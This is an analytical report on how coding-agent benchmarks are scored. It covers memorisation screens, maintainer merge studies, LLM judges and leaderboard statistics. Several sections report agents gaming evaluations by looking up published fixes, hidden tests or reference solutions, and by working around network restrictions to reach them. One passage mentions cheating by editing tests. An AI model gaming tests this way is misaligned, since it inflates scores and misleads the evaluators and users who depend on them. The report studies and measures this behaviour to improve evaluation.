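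Anthropic did something like this when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model read each patch and estimated the probability that the author model had memorized it. Word-for-word copies and distinctive comments raised the estimate, while overlap that any competent solution would have counted little. If the screen flagged a problem for any one model, Anthropic removed that problem from every model's score. This kind of screen works best on long fixes, because when the whole fix is one obvious line, a model will write the same thing whether it memorized the fix or worked it out.

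### From rare lookups to most of the successes

Retrieval is easier to detect than contamination because the run leaves a log of every page and file the agent opened. The logs can be thousands of lines long, so evaluators have a language model read them.

CAISI, NIST's center for testing AI systems, checked its logs for copied fixes in late 2025 and found very few on SWE-bench Verified. Five models had each attempted 498 tasks once. In two attempts, OpenAI's o3 read a newer version of the library and copied the existing fix. NIST reports that 0.1% of the logs contained a success of this kind and calls that figure a lower bound. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in a project's history, but never at the fix it needed.

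In 2026, the lab Poolside noticed the problem when a model still in training jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend, to about 64%. That score would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, traces the rise to the project history that came with each task. The history still recorded later changes, including the fix, and the model had learned to search it.

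The most detailed study is Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, from Cursor. Reward hacking means earning credit for a task without showing the ability it is supposed to measure. The study used an automated auditor to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor was given the task and the full log, but not whether the run had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix.

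In 57% of all runs, Opus 4.8 found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the later fix in the project history. One agent found a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another was trying to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data files, but the test machine had a newer version that already contained the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the solution.

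Cursor then reran the benchmark after replacing each project's history with a single entry and blocking internet access except to a list of sites that distribute software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a percentage point.

The 63% and the 14-point drop are compatible because they measure different things. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1%, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't do this, so it could probably have worked out around three quarters of the fixes it retrieved. It may have looked them up because that was quicker.

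The formula above also explains why Composer lost more than Opus. Without lookups, Opus 4.8 failed 27% of the tasks, and lookups turned about half of those failures into passes. Composer failed 46%, and lookups turned slightly less than half of those into passes. So Composer was no better at finding answers, but it had more failures that lookups could turn into passes.

The unrestricted score of 87.1% is also well above 75% to 77%, the most a model could score on Pro if every task with overly strict tests or missing requirements were impossible. A model that copies the original fix also copies the function names those tests require, so retrieval hides the benchmark's broken tests as well as the model's limits.

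The 69.2% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8 in June is closer to Cursor's restricted result than to its unrestricted one, so this evidence doesn't justify taking 14 points off Anthropic's published scores.

### How the order changes

Cursor published a fuller table for SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of the same design with projects in several programming languages. It covers 18 combinations of model and effort setting, including these six:

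| Model and effort | Standard setup | Place | Restricted setup | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.5% | 8 | 74.4% | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 9 | 71.6% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 10 | 75.2% | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 11 | 74.4% | 13 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 15 | 76.1% | 8 |

Opus 4.6 trails GPT-5.4 by 2.7 points in the standard setup and leads it by 0.9 in the restricted one. On a few hundred tasks, neither gap is large enough to show which model is better. The reversal between Opus 4.6 and Composer 2.5 is more convincing. Composer leads by 2.8 points when it can look things up and trails by 4.5 when it can't.

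The same model ranks first in both setups, but the gap between it and the others changes. At max effort, Opus 4.8 scores 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard setup but only 6.0 points higher in the restricted one, so about 60% of the apparent progress between these two models disappears. Retrieval also exaggerates the benefit of a higher effort setting. Going from low to max effort raises Opus 4.8's score by 11.7 points in the standard setup and 7.7 in the restricted one.

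These results may not fully apply elsewhere. Cursor used old copies of the tasks, and SWE-bench's makers have since removed the later history from theirs, so agents in a standard run today would have fewer answers to find. Jain says the size of the gaps also depends on the prompt. Agents tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

The restricted scores may also be too low, because blocking the web removes legitimate help along with the answers. A developer fixing a bug can read documentation and look at how other libraries handle the same problem. Opus 4.6's score barely fell under the same restrictions, which suggests that the tasks don't require much of this help, though newer models may rely on it more. However, the restrictions left package sites accessible, and these distribute later versions of many of the libraries under test. In CAISI's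 runs, o3 had used that route. Jain calls the network control a "best-effort" measure.

Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells Composer in competition with Claude and GPT. It also makes CursorBench, which uses code from non-public repositories and is an alternative Jain recommends. But the study reflects worse on Composer than on any other model, and Cursor says it no longer treats Composer's standard score on Pro as reliable. The software company Superconductor also reports signs that xAI's Grok 4.5 copied the existing change in 20 of 30 solutions, which it had rarely seen other agents do.

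GPT models generally had smaller gaps in Cursor's runs, between 1.1 and 3.8 points in the table, so an unrestricted leaderboard would have favored the newer Claude models and Composer over them. NIST describes this as a fairness problem because loopholes in effect penalize the models that stay closest to what the evaluator intended.

### Tasks without a published answer

The usual remedy for contamination is to test a model only on problems newer than its training data. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, popularized this approach by recording when each problem appeared. SWE-rebench does the same for GitHub issues. The cloud company Nebius runs that benchmark, and its announcement, *SWE-rebench*, promises frequent new tasks, the same harness for every model, and a warning on any result that includes tasks older than the model.

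The February 2026 round of SWE-rebench, last updated in April, has 57 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 at medium effort with 64.4%. The open-weight model GLM-5, the coding agent Junie and GPT-5.4 at medium effort share third place with 62.8%. One task is worth 1.8 points, so the top five are within a task and a half of each other. With five runs per task and the assumptions used earlier for other benchmarks, a gap must be about 10 points to be significant. The top 22 of the 34 entries are closer together than that.

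The order also changes from month to month. In January, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% and its Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9%. In February, K2.5 led 58.5% to 57.4%. By then SWE-rebench had new tasks, had dropped its limit of 80 steps, and had started telling agents the names of functions that some of the tests call, so the higher scores don't mean that either model improved by that much.

SWE-rebench could reduce the noise by pooling several months of tasks, and it now has 860 in all. But adding earlier months makes the set older and disqualifies more of the newest models. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, so under SWE-rebench's rule even the February tasks are too old for it. To build a large set of only fresh tasks, the benchmark's makers would have to collect far more than 57 a month.

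Agents may also be able to look up the fixes for fresh GitHub issues, because each task starts from a fix that is already public. SWE-rebench turns off the built-in web search in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Junie had no such switch, so the organizers checked by hand that its runs hadn't relied on outside searches. Even without a search tool, though, an agent with a command line can often download pages if it still has network access.

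Evaluators can avoid both problems by commissioning tasks that nobody has solved in public. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, had practising engineers write 100 new change requests for 87 open-source projects, along with private reference solutions. The code is public, but there is no merged fix to remember or to find. Pigott ran seven models five times each:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% |
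| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 | 32% to 34% |

The difference between the top two isn't significant, but the 17-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 is much larger than most gaps on public benchmarks. Contamination and retrieval can't explain it. The choice of tasks might explain some of it, because Pigott kept the tasks that were difficult for current models, which can lower some models' scores more than others'. Pigott has published 24 of the tasks and kept the other 76 private. The published tasks will gradually become less useful as a test, but they let outsiders judge what the rest are like.

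Testing on private company code is a stronger safeguard, since neither the code nor the solution is on the public internet. Specific Labs licensed such code for Real-SWE. But readers then have to trust whoever runs the test. In the GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI reported 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark whose tasks OpenAI estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. It gave a score for GPT-5.4 but none for any competitor's model, and Ganhotra notes that it disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks.

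### Blocking lookups or scoring them as zero

Benchmarks built from public fixes can still be useful if evaluators deal with retrieval during the run, but blocking it is hard. Adams and colleagues removed the later history from their tasks, and their agent turned to GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the setup and grading software also needed it, and reading the source code of other libraries is a normal part of the work. With GitHub blocked, agents tried web archives, package sites and another code host, though not always successfully. Some tasks can't run offline, such as one in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that starts with downloading a video.

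Poolside also added a sentence to each prompt telling the agent not to copy existing solutions. A version of its model that was especially prone to copying then did it less, but didn't stop. Every evaluator should probably add such a sentence anyway, because checking whether someone has already fixed a bug is good practice in ordinary work, and an agent has no clear reason to avoid it unless told not to.

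Artificial Analysis lets models use the internet and gives zero to any run that used the answer. For FrontierCode 2.0, it uses a scanner from Cognition that searches each log for signs that the model looked up the answer. A run that opened the original pull request, for example, automatically gets zero. If a passing run shows less clear signs, such as a download from a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 5.5 decides whether the run counts.

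For Terminal-Bench 4.1, a reviewer agent running Claude Sonnet 5 reads the full log of every run that passed, together with the tests and the reference solution. It must judge the run by what the tested agent obtained, not by which sites it visited. The tested agent may read a library's documentation and then write the code, but it may not copy the expected output, even if it rewrites that output or also does real work. If it searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task, it keeps its credit.

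These judges can make mistakes in both directions. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives agents easy opportunities to cheat, a language model was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating, such as editing the tests or writing the expected answers into the code. Retrieval produces more ambiguous cases. On a Terminal-Bench task about rendering an image, Poolside's agent found a small, well-known program that solves a similar problem and took ideas from it. Adams and colleagues decline to call that cheating outright, since recognizing a solved problem is a large part of a programmer's skill. They also warn that judges only catch tricks their designers already know.

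Even with a perfect judge, scoring retrieved fixes as zero doesn't measure the same thing as preventing the model from looking them up. If Cursor had scored every retrieved fix as zero, Opus 4.8 would have got about 32% on SWE-Bench Pro, but it solved 73% when it couldn't look up the answers. The 32% reflects both the model's ability and how often it looked up fixes. Repeating the flagged runs with the network closed would take more compute but give a better estimate of ability, because it doesn't assume that a model that looked up a fix couldn't have written it.

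Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of each model's runs that would have passed but got a zero for reward hacking. On a pass-or-fail benchmark such as Terminal-Bench, readers can use this rate to estimate the range in which the model's score would fall if it hadn't cheated. The lower limit is the published score, which counts every run where the model cheated as a failure. The upper limit is the published score plus the rate. If two models' ranges overlap, the difference between their scores may come from how often they looked for the answer rather than how well they program.

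## Is code that passes the tests good enough to merge?

A model can work out a fix by itself, pass fair tests, and still write a patch that the project doesn't want. Maintainers have to look after a change for years, so they also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. SWE-bench Verified scores don't measure these qualities, but in March 2026 the research organization METR published a study in which maintainers checked patches written for the benchmark for them.

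### What maintainers thought of passing patches

METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 model-written patches, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

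Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects set back to the date of each issue. They had to treat the patches like any other contribution, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks couldn't run in these old copies, so the researchers told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. The researchers also asked them not to count missing new tests against a patch, which favored the models. The maintainers didn't know which patches a model had written, though they may sometimes have guessed. They saw the same issue several times with patches from different models, but this made them neither harsher nor more lenient.

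The reviewers also judged 47 of the original human fixes, which were mixed in with the AI patches. They accepted only 68% of these fixes, although the projects had merged all of them years earlier. Maintainers differ in taste, and these four were working without their usual tools.

METR therefore divides every merge rate by 68%. A model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%, and a model whose patches were as acceptable as the human fixes would get 100%. The test scores need no adjustment because the human fixes always pass the tests.

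On this scale, the merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% with the adjustment. Maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches.

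The standard error of 2.7 is too small because it treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 human fixes, the true figure could easily be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. Some reviewers may also have recognized fixes that were already in their project, which would raise the 68% and make the gap look wider. Four reviewers are also too few to represent maintainers in general. The gap did appear in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but only one person reviewed pytest, so it's impossible to tell whether the project or the reviewer is strict.

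The reviewers weren't mostly objecting to small details. They also rated how far each patch had got toward being mergeable, and 85% of the human fixes got at least 80% of the way. When the researchers counted every patch that reached 80% as a pass, the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

### Is the gap growing?

The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error is 5.5 and METR calls this only weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out. For scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

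Some of the slowing would also have occurred even if passing patches had been no worse than before. Between the oldest and the newest model, the test score on these tasks rose from about 32% to 66%. If maintainers had always accepted 58% of passing patches, the adjusted share, the merge rate would have risen from 19% to 38%, and the gap between the two rates would have widened from 13 points to 28. The trend is therefore poor evidence that labs were training models to pass tests at the expense of quality.

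The study also converts both scores into a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon is about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. The same reviews produce both this sevenfold difference and the halved score. The horizon changes more because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so lowering them at every task length moves the 50% point a long way. Most SWE-bench tasks are short, and METR warns that these estimates rely on extrapolation.

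### Why they said no

For each rejected patch, the maintainers recorded whether the main problem was code quality, damage to other code, or a failure to fix the issue at all. The mix differed between models:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without fixing the problem.
- Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. Many that would once have failed the tests now worked but were badly written.
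- Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, and improved mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 passed 61 tasks, about as many as the two newer Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

The last case matters most for leaderboards. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were one task apart on the tests, so a ranking by test score would have shown them as roughly equal despite their difference in quality. The study reviewed only about 60 patches per model, which is too few to measure that difference precisely.

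Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. OpenAI later used this kind of prompting with GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, asking for "clean, mergeable code". The study also covers one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model dates from September 2025.

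According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, pointed out that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. That would be reassuring if the maintainers' time horizon grew as fast as the one based on tests, but the study can't show whether it does, because its confidence interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 to 2 months.

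### Would maintainers have merged the failures?

The main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as rejected, although maintainers reviewed only a few of them. It does so because people had screened Verified's tests for fairness and a small check had found little wrong. In that check, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample wasn't random, and it is small enough to be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

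OpenAI's February audit undermines the first reason. More than half of the audited tasks had tests that were too strict or that checked for behavior the prompt did not mention, so many of the patches that failed those tasks may have been good.

This assumption probably makes the gap between the published score and the merge rate look a little too wide, but it can't be the main cause. In an extreme case, half of all failing patches would be correct and maintainers would accept them at the same 58% rate as passing patches. The models failed about 42% of the tasks, so the adjusted merge rate would rise by 42 × 0.5 × 0.58, or 12 points, leaving half of the 24-point gap. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests added at most 7 to 12 points to a submission's score, which would add 4 to 7 points to the merge rate.

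Repairing the tests would raise the test scores more than it would raise the merge rate, because maintainers reject many correct patches. So the gap between working code and mergeable code may be wider than 24 points.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on 2026 models with human reviewers. The newer evidence comes from benchmarks designed to check automatically for problems a reviewer would object to.

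### FrontierCode's blockers

Cognition designed FrontierCode to answer METR's question automatically. For version 1.0, maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Lu and colleagues describe several kinds of check:

- Hidden tests check that the patch works, and commands check that the project still builds and meets its own formatting rules.
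- The grader runs the model's own tests on the old, broken code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there wouldn't have caught the bug.
- Scope checks limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change.
- A language model reads the patch and scores qualities such as readability.
- On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and wording that the patch uses, and the tests then run as usual.

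The last method addresses the fault in SWE-bench's Pylint task, whose tests required a particular function name. But the model that adapts the tests can introduce new errors.

In FrontierCode, failing any blocker reduces the whole score to zero. One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings in a C++ program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the standard error output. Users see the same text either way, but if somebody later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. The objection is reasonable, but in a real review it would lead to a one-line comment and a quick correction. FrontierCode measures whether a patch is ready to merge at the first attempt, which is stricter than whether the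 model can produce a mergeable patch.

The zero rule also makes scores very sensitive to the number of blockers. If a model clears each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, it clears all of them in 60% of its runs on a task with ten blockers, but in only 49% on a task with 14. According to Cognition, FrontierCode 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. The best score fell from 54.6% to 45.5% in October 2026, and some of that drop must come from the added criteria. For the same reason, the 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of the top-scoring model's everyday work.

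Many of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting conditions that the prompt doesn't state but that a model should be able to infer from the request and the code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a sibling part, a thorough developer would fix both.

Criteria like this resemble what OpenAI counted as a fault in SWE-bench, as in the SymPy task whose tests covered two bugs that the prompt didn't mention. The difference must be whether a competent developer would have found the unmentioned problems without being told. A developer fixing one mistake would probably find a second copy of it, but probably not an unrelated mistake in the same function. FrontierCode relies on the maintainers' judgment about this, which outsiders can't check because the tasks are private.

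Lu and colleagues appear to have taken the problem seriously, and few ordinary benchmarks are checked this thoroughly. Each task's author had to act as a lazy programmer and try to get a wrong solution past the grading, then write a valid solution that differed from the reference and see whether it passed. They also had to write four solutions of different quality and confirm that the scores differed accordingly. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

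The published results of this checking are less clear. The announcement says in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications of any kind than other leading benchmarks. These are different claims, and neither shows how often the language-model judge agrees with a maintainer about the same patch.

FrontierCode can also be stricter than the projects themselves. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because Cognition's review found edge cases that the merged code got wrong. In one case an agent found a security hole in a project's own code. Correcting such mistakes improves the reference solutions, but some merged human changes would probably score zero as a result.

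### Senior SWE-Bench and the "tasteful solve"

Senior SWE-Bench, from Snorkel AI and researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Half of the tasks are private. The prompts are short and informal. In one, the agent has to find out why a database's backlog keeps growing until somebody restarts the system.

The benchmark publishes two scores for each model. A basic solve means the code works, so it has to pass tests written in advance and, for new features, tests that a second agent writes to fit the submitted solution. This agent follows an expert's recipe for what to test. If the original developer named a new feature's folder `steps`, a model that names it `phases` can still pass.

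For a solve to count as tasteful in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, the solution must also satisfy a rubric for the task, be less than twice as long as the reference solution, follow the project's practices, and compare well enough with an expert's solution. A language model judges the last two on a five-point scale, and any score above 2 passes.

The two scores offer a rough substitute for a maintainer study of 2026 models, since they separate code that works from code that a reviewer might accept. The leaderboard in late November 2026 included these results:

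| Model and effort | Basic solve | Tasteful solve | Tasteful share of basic solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
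| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

In both families, the share of working solutions that also pass for quality rose sharply from the oldest model and then leveled off at around 60%. Opus 4.8 solved slightly fewer tasks than Opus 4.7 on the basic measure, but its tasteful solve rate was 12 points higher, an improvement that a leaderboard based on tests alone wouldn't have shown. If these figures are right, more than a third of the leading models' working code still fails on quality, which would suggest that the gap METR found hasn't closed.

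Whether they are right depends on the judge. The benchmark's lead researcher, Henry Ehrenberg, defends the design in a talk, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (July 2026). The judge compares a patch with the code around it and doesn't apply general style rules. For instance, it shouldn't require a comment on every function in a project that doesn't write such comments. The pass mark is deliberately low, equivalent to anything better than a D at school. Ehrenberg acknowledges that several parts of the grading can give a different answer each time, but he considers this an acceptable trade-off for realistic prompts.

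Ehrenberg also gives a useful rule for what a grader may require beyond the prompt. It may require practices that the rest of the code depends on, such as using the existing login system, and precautions with no sensible alternative, such as not returning 20 million items in one reply. Everything else is the developer's choice. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria would be easier to trust if Cognition had published a rule like this.

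### The same code, graded again

In the summer of 2026, Luu tested how stable the verdicts were in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*. An agent had the judge grade each public solution by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ten more times, so any change in verdict had to come from the grading. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Ehrenberg (2026) lists as the default for the public tasks in *Senior SWE-Bench (v2026.06)*.

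The verdict on whether a solution was tasteful differed from the official one 23% of the time. Nearly all of these differences came from the comparison with the expert's solution, where the verdict differed in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for project practices and 3% for the task rubric. The overall rate is lower than 32% because a different verdict on one check doesn't change the result for a solution that fails another check.

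A flip rate of 32% suggests that many solutions score close to the pass mark, so the mark is probably not very low. If only clearly poor code failed, most solutions would score well above the mark, and a little noise in the judge's scores wouldn't matter. The specific criteria did much better, which supports FrontierCode's approach of asking the judge narrow questions that a maintainer has written for the task.

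The judge's inconsistency adds noise to a model's total score. If the judge passes a given solution with probability *g*, two gradings of it disagree with probability 2*g*(1−*g*). A flip rate of 23% therefore means that *g*(1−*g*) averages 0.115, so on 100 tasks the judge alone adds a standard error of √(0.115/100), or 3.4 points. The real figure is smaller, because a flipped verdict on taste doesn't change the score when the code has already failed its tests. But Luu had seen people share a chart on which the top models were 0.6 points apart, and regrading could easily reverse a lead that small.

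Regrading with another judge had a larger effect. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded the solutions, the number judged tasteful fell by more than half for both models, including GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Averaging more verdicts from one judge won't remove this difference, because the two judges apply different standards. Luu doesn't claim to know which judge is closer to the truth. So we can't conclude from the tasteful solve rate that, for example, the best model writes senior-quality code 39% of the time. The rate may still rank models sensibly if a stricter judge lowers all their scores about equally.

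The results that Luu regraded came from a single run per task, so the scores are affected by variation between the model's runs as well as variation in the judge's grading. Snorkel AI's leaderboard page now describes a panel that averages the scores of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which should make the grading steadier. But Fable 5's tasteful solve rate was 29.1% in July and 34.7% on the November leaderboard. The model was the same, so the difference must be due to chance or to changes in how Snorkel AI ran and graded it.

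### Failing by two lines

A sharp cutoff can give the wrong answer even when the measurement is exact. Luu's best example is a bug that left the comparison dates blank in a report in Plausible, a web analytics program. The program added the dates to a part of an object that it left out when it sent the data to the browser. The developer's fix changes one line of code to convert the object to a simpler type before adding the dates.

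The benchmark counts that as two lines, one deleted and one added. A patch fails if it is at least twice as long, so the limit is three lines. Three models handled it as follows:

- Claude Opus 4.8 also replaced one line with another, and its solution counted as tasteful.
- Claude Opus 4.7 made the same two function calls as the developer but put each on its own line to make them easier to read. That comes to one line deleted and four added. It failed, although the code does exactly what the reference solution does.
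- Fable 5 made the conversion in a shared part of the program and adjusted a second file to match. Its four lines of code were one too many. A maintainer might well object that the change reaches too far, but its length is hardly the problem.

Opus 4.7 would have passed if it had written the same code with fewer line breaks. On a longer task, GLM-5.2 passed with 121 lines, compared with 61 in the reference, and would have failed with one more.

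Luu suggests replacing the cutoff with a gradual penalty. If the reference has *R* lines and the patch has *N*, the length score could be 2*R*/(*R* + *N*), which is 1 when they are equal and falls slowly as the patch gets longer. GLM-5.2's patch would score 0.670 with 121 lines and 0.667 with 122. Opus 4.7's would score 0.57, which is still harsh for a few line breaks, so very short fixes would need some extra allowance. Any such formula and the weights for combining it with the other scores are arbitrary. Luu argues that the cutoff is just as arbitrary, but looks less so because nobody has to write it as a formula.

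Merging is a yes-or-no decision, but a maintainer makes it after weighing everything together, and will forgive two extra lines in an otherwise excellent patch. A rule that rejects a patch for any single failure doesn't allow for that. Blockers make sense for problems that would stop a merge, such as a security hole. Length and general quality would be better as part of a weighted score, which is how FrontierCode treats its non-blocking criteria.

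### Do the judges agree with people?

Snorkel AI (2026) says in its press release that human reviewers helped calibrate the taste judge, but neither it nor Cognition reports how often the reviewers and the judge agree. The available measurements of agreement come from other benchmarks and vary with the question the judge has to answer.

Language model judges do best on specific yes-or-no rules. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), where agents build whole projects, a language model checked whether submissions broke explicit requirements. It agreed with the majority of the human reviewers 85.2% of the time, and its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.71 out of 1. That is good for a single check, but errors matter much more when a solution must pass several checks and failing any one means a score of zero. With five such checks and independent errors, the judge would get all five right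 only 45% of the time.

Agreement is weaker when the judge has to assess quality more freely. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) asked judges to count a patch's problems in 18 areas of code quality. Two experienced Java developers did the same for 100 patches, and the correlation between their counts and the judges' ranged from 0.395 to 0.684.

A judge can also err in only one direction. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on 292 human-labeled cases in which a tool had combined two conflicting versions of a program. The judge never accepted a result that people had marked as undesirable, but it rejected 35% of the good ones. Scores from such a judge are minimums, which makes them easier to interpret than scores from a judge that errs in both directions.

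Human reviewers disagree too. METR's maintainers turned down 32% of fixes that their own projects had merged, so no judge could match every maintainer's decisions. The judge's 23% flip rate looks less alarming by comparison, although the two figures aren't quite comparable. The maintainers were reviewing old code that other people had merged years earlier, while the same judge gave different verdicts on the same patch.

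A judge's mistakes matter more on a leaderboard if they favor some models over others. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with the test results for patches from 35 submissions on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Every judge's error rate differed between submissions, even on the same tasks. Among patches that had failed the tests, the judges accepted more of those written by stronger agents. A ranking by these judges would exaggerate the lead of the best agents, unless the judges were right and the tests were wrong. That is quite possible on Verified, because the strongest agents probably write most of the correct code that its tests reject.

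Only people can settle which of the two it is. Cognition and Snorkel AI, which already work with maintainers and expert reviewers, could ask several of them to grade a hundred patches from the leading models without seeing the judge's verdicts. They could then publish, for each model, how often the reviewers agreed with the judge and with one another.

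## Why do leaderboards put different models first?

In the summer of 2026, two widely cited coding leaderboards disagreed about which lab was ahead. On DeepSWE, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost level with Anthropic's newer Fable 5 and well ahead of Opus 4.8. On Senior SWE-Bench, Fable 5 came first, and Opus 4.8 was just above GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model. Luu kept seeing people cite one or the other to prove that their favorite model was better. Luu found neither ranking plausible, because each put one lab's previous generation about level with or above the other lab's current one.

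Both leaderboards ran every model in mini-SWE-agent, so the harness can't explain why they put different models first. The scores below come from *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Ehrenberg's *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), and Ehrenberg's 30 July post announcing changes to the benchmark. "Working" is the basic solve rate, and "tasteful" is the rate after the code-quality checks.

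| Model | DeepSWE 1.1, June | Senior, working, 7 July | Senior, tasteful, 7 July | Senior, tasteful, 30 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 70% | 46.5% | 29.1% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 56.8% | 15.9% | 29.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 59% | 39.8% | 25.0% | 30.5% |

### Could a few other tasks have reversed the order?

Luu compared GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, both at xhigh effort. GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Opus 4.8 scored 54%. Over four runs per task, GPT-5.5 did better on 57 of the 113 tasks, Opus 4.8 did better on 22, and they tied on 34.

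A sign test measures how likely luck alone is to produce a split like that. It leaves out the ties and treats each of the other 79 tasks as a coin toss, as if the two models were equally good. GPT-5.5 would then win an average of 39.5, with a standard deviation of √79/2, or 4.4. Its 57 wins are 3.9 standard deviations above that average, and a split this uneven would occur about once in 10,000 tries. The test assumes that the tasks are independent, which is reasonable here because they come from 91 different projects. Because it counts tasks rather than runs, it also accounts for luck in which tasks Datacurve wrote. Another 113 tasks of the same kind would almost certainly put GPT-5.5 ahead again.

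Luu argued in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that changing a few of the roughly 100 tasks could move Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, but it would take at least eight replacements, all chosen to favor Opus. The gap of 13 points on 113 tasks equals almost 15 tasks. One replacement can close it by at most two tasks, by removing a task that GPT-5.5 always passes and Opus 4.8 never does, and adding one with the opposite result. With Opus 4.8 at max effort, where it scored 59%, the minimum is five replacements.

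Luu argued that the best models pass most tasks either every time or never, so the few remaining tasks decide the order. The later count doesn't fit this very well, since the two models scored differently on 79 of the 113 tasks, though on some of them the difference may have been a single run. Luu is right about first place, because Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by about three tasks, and two well-chosen task replacements would have put GPT-5.5 ahead.

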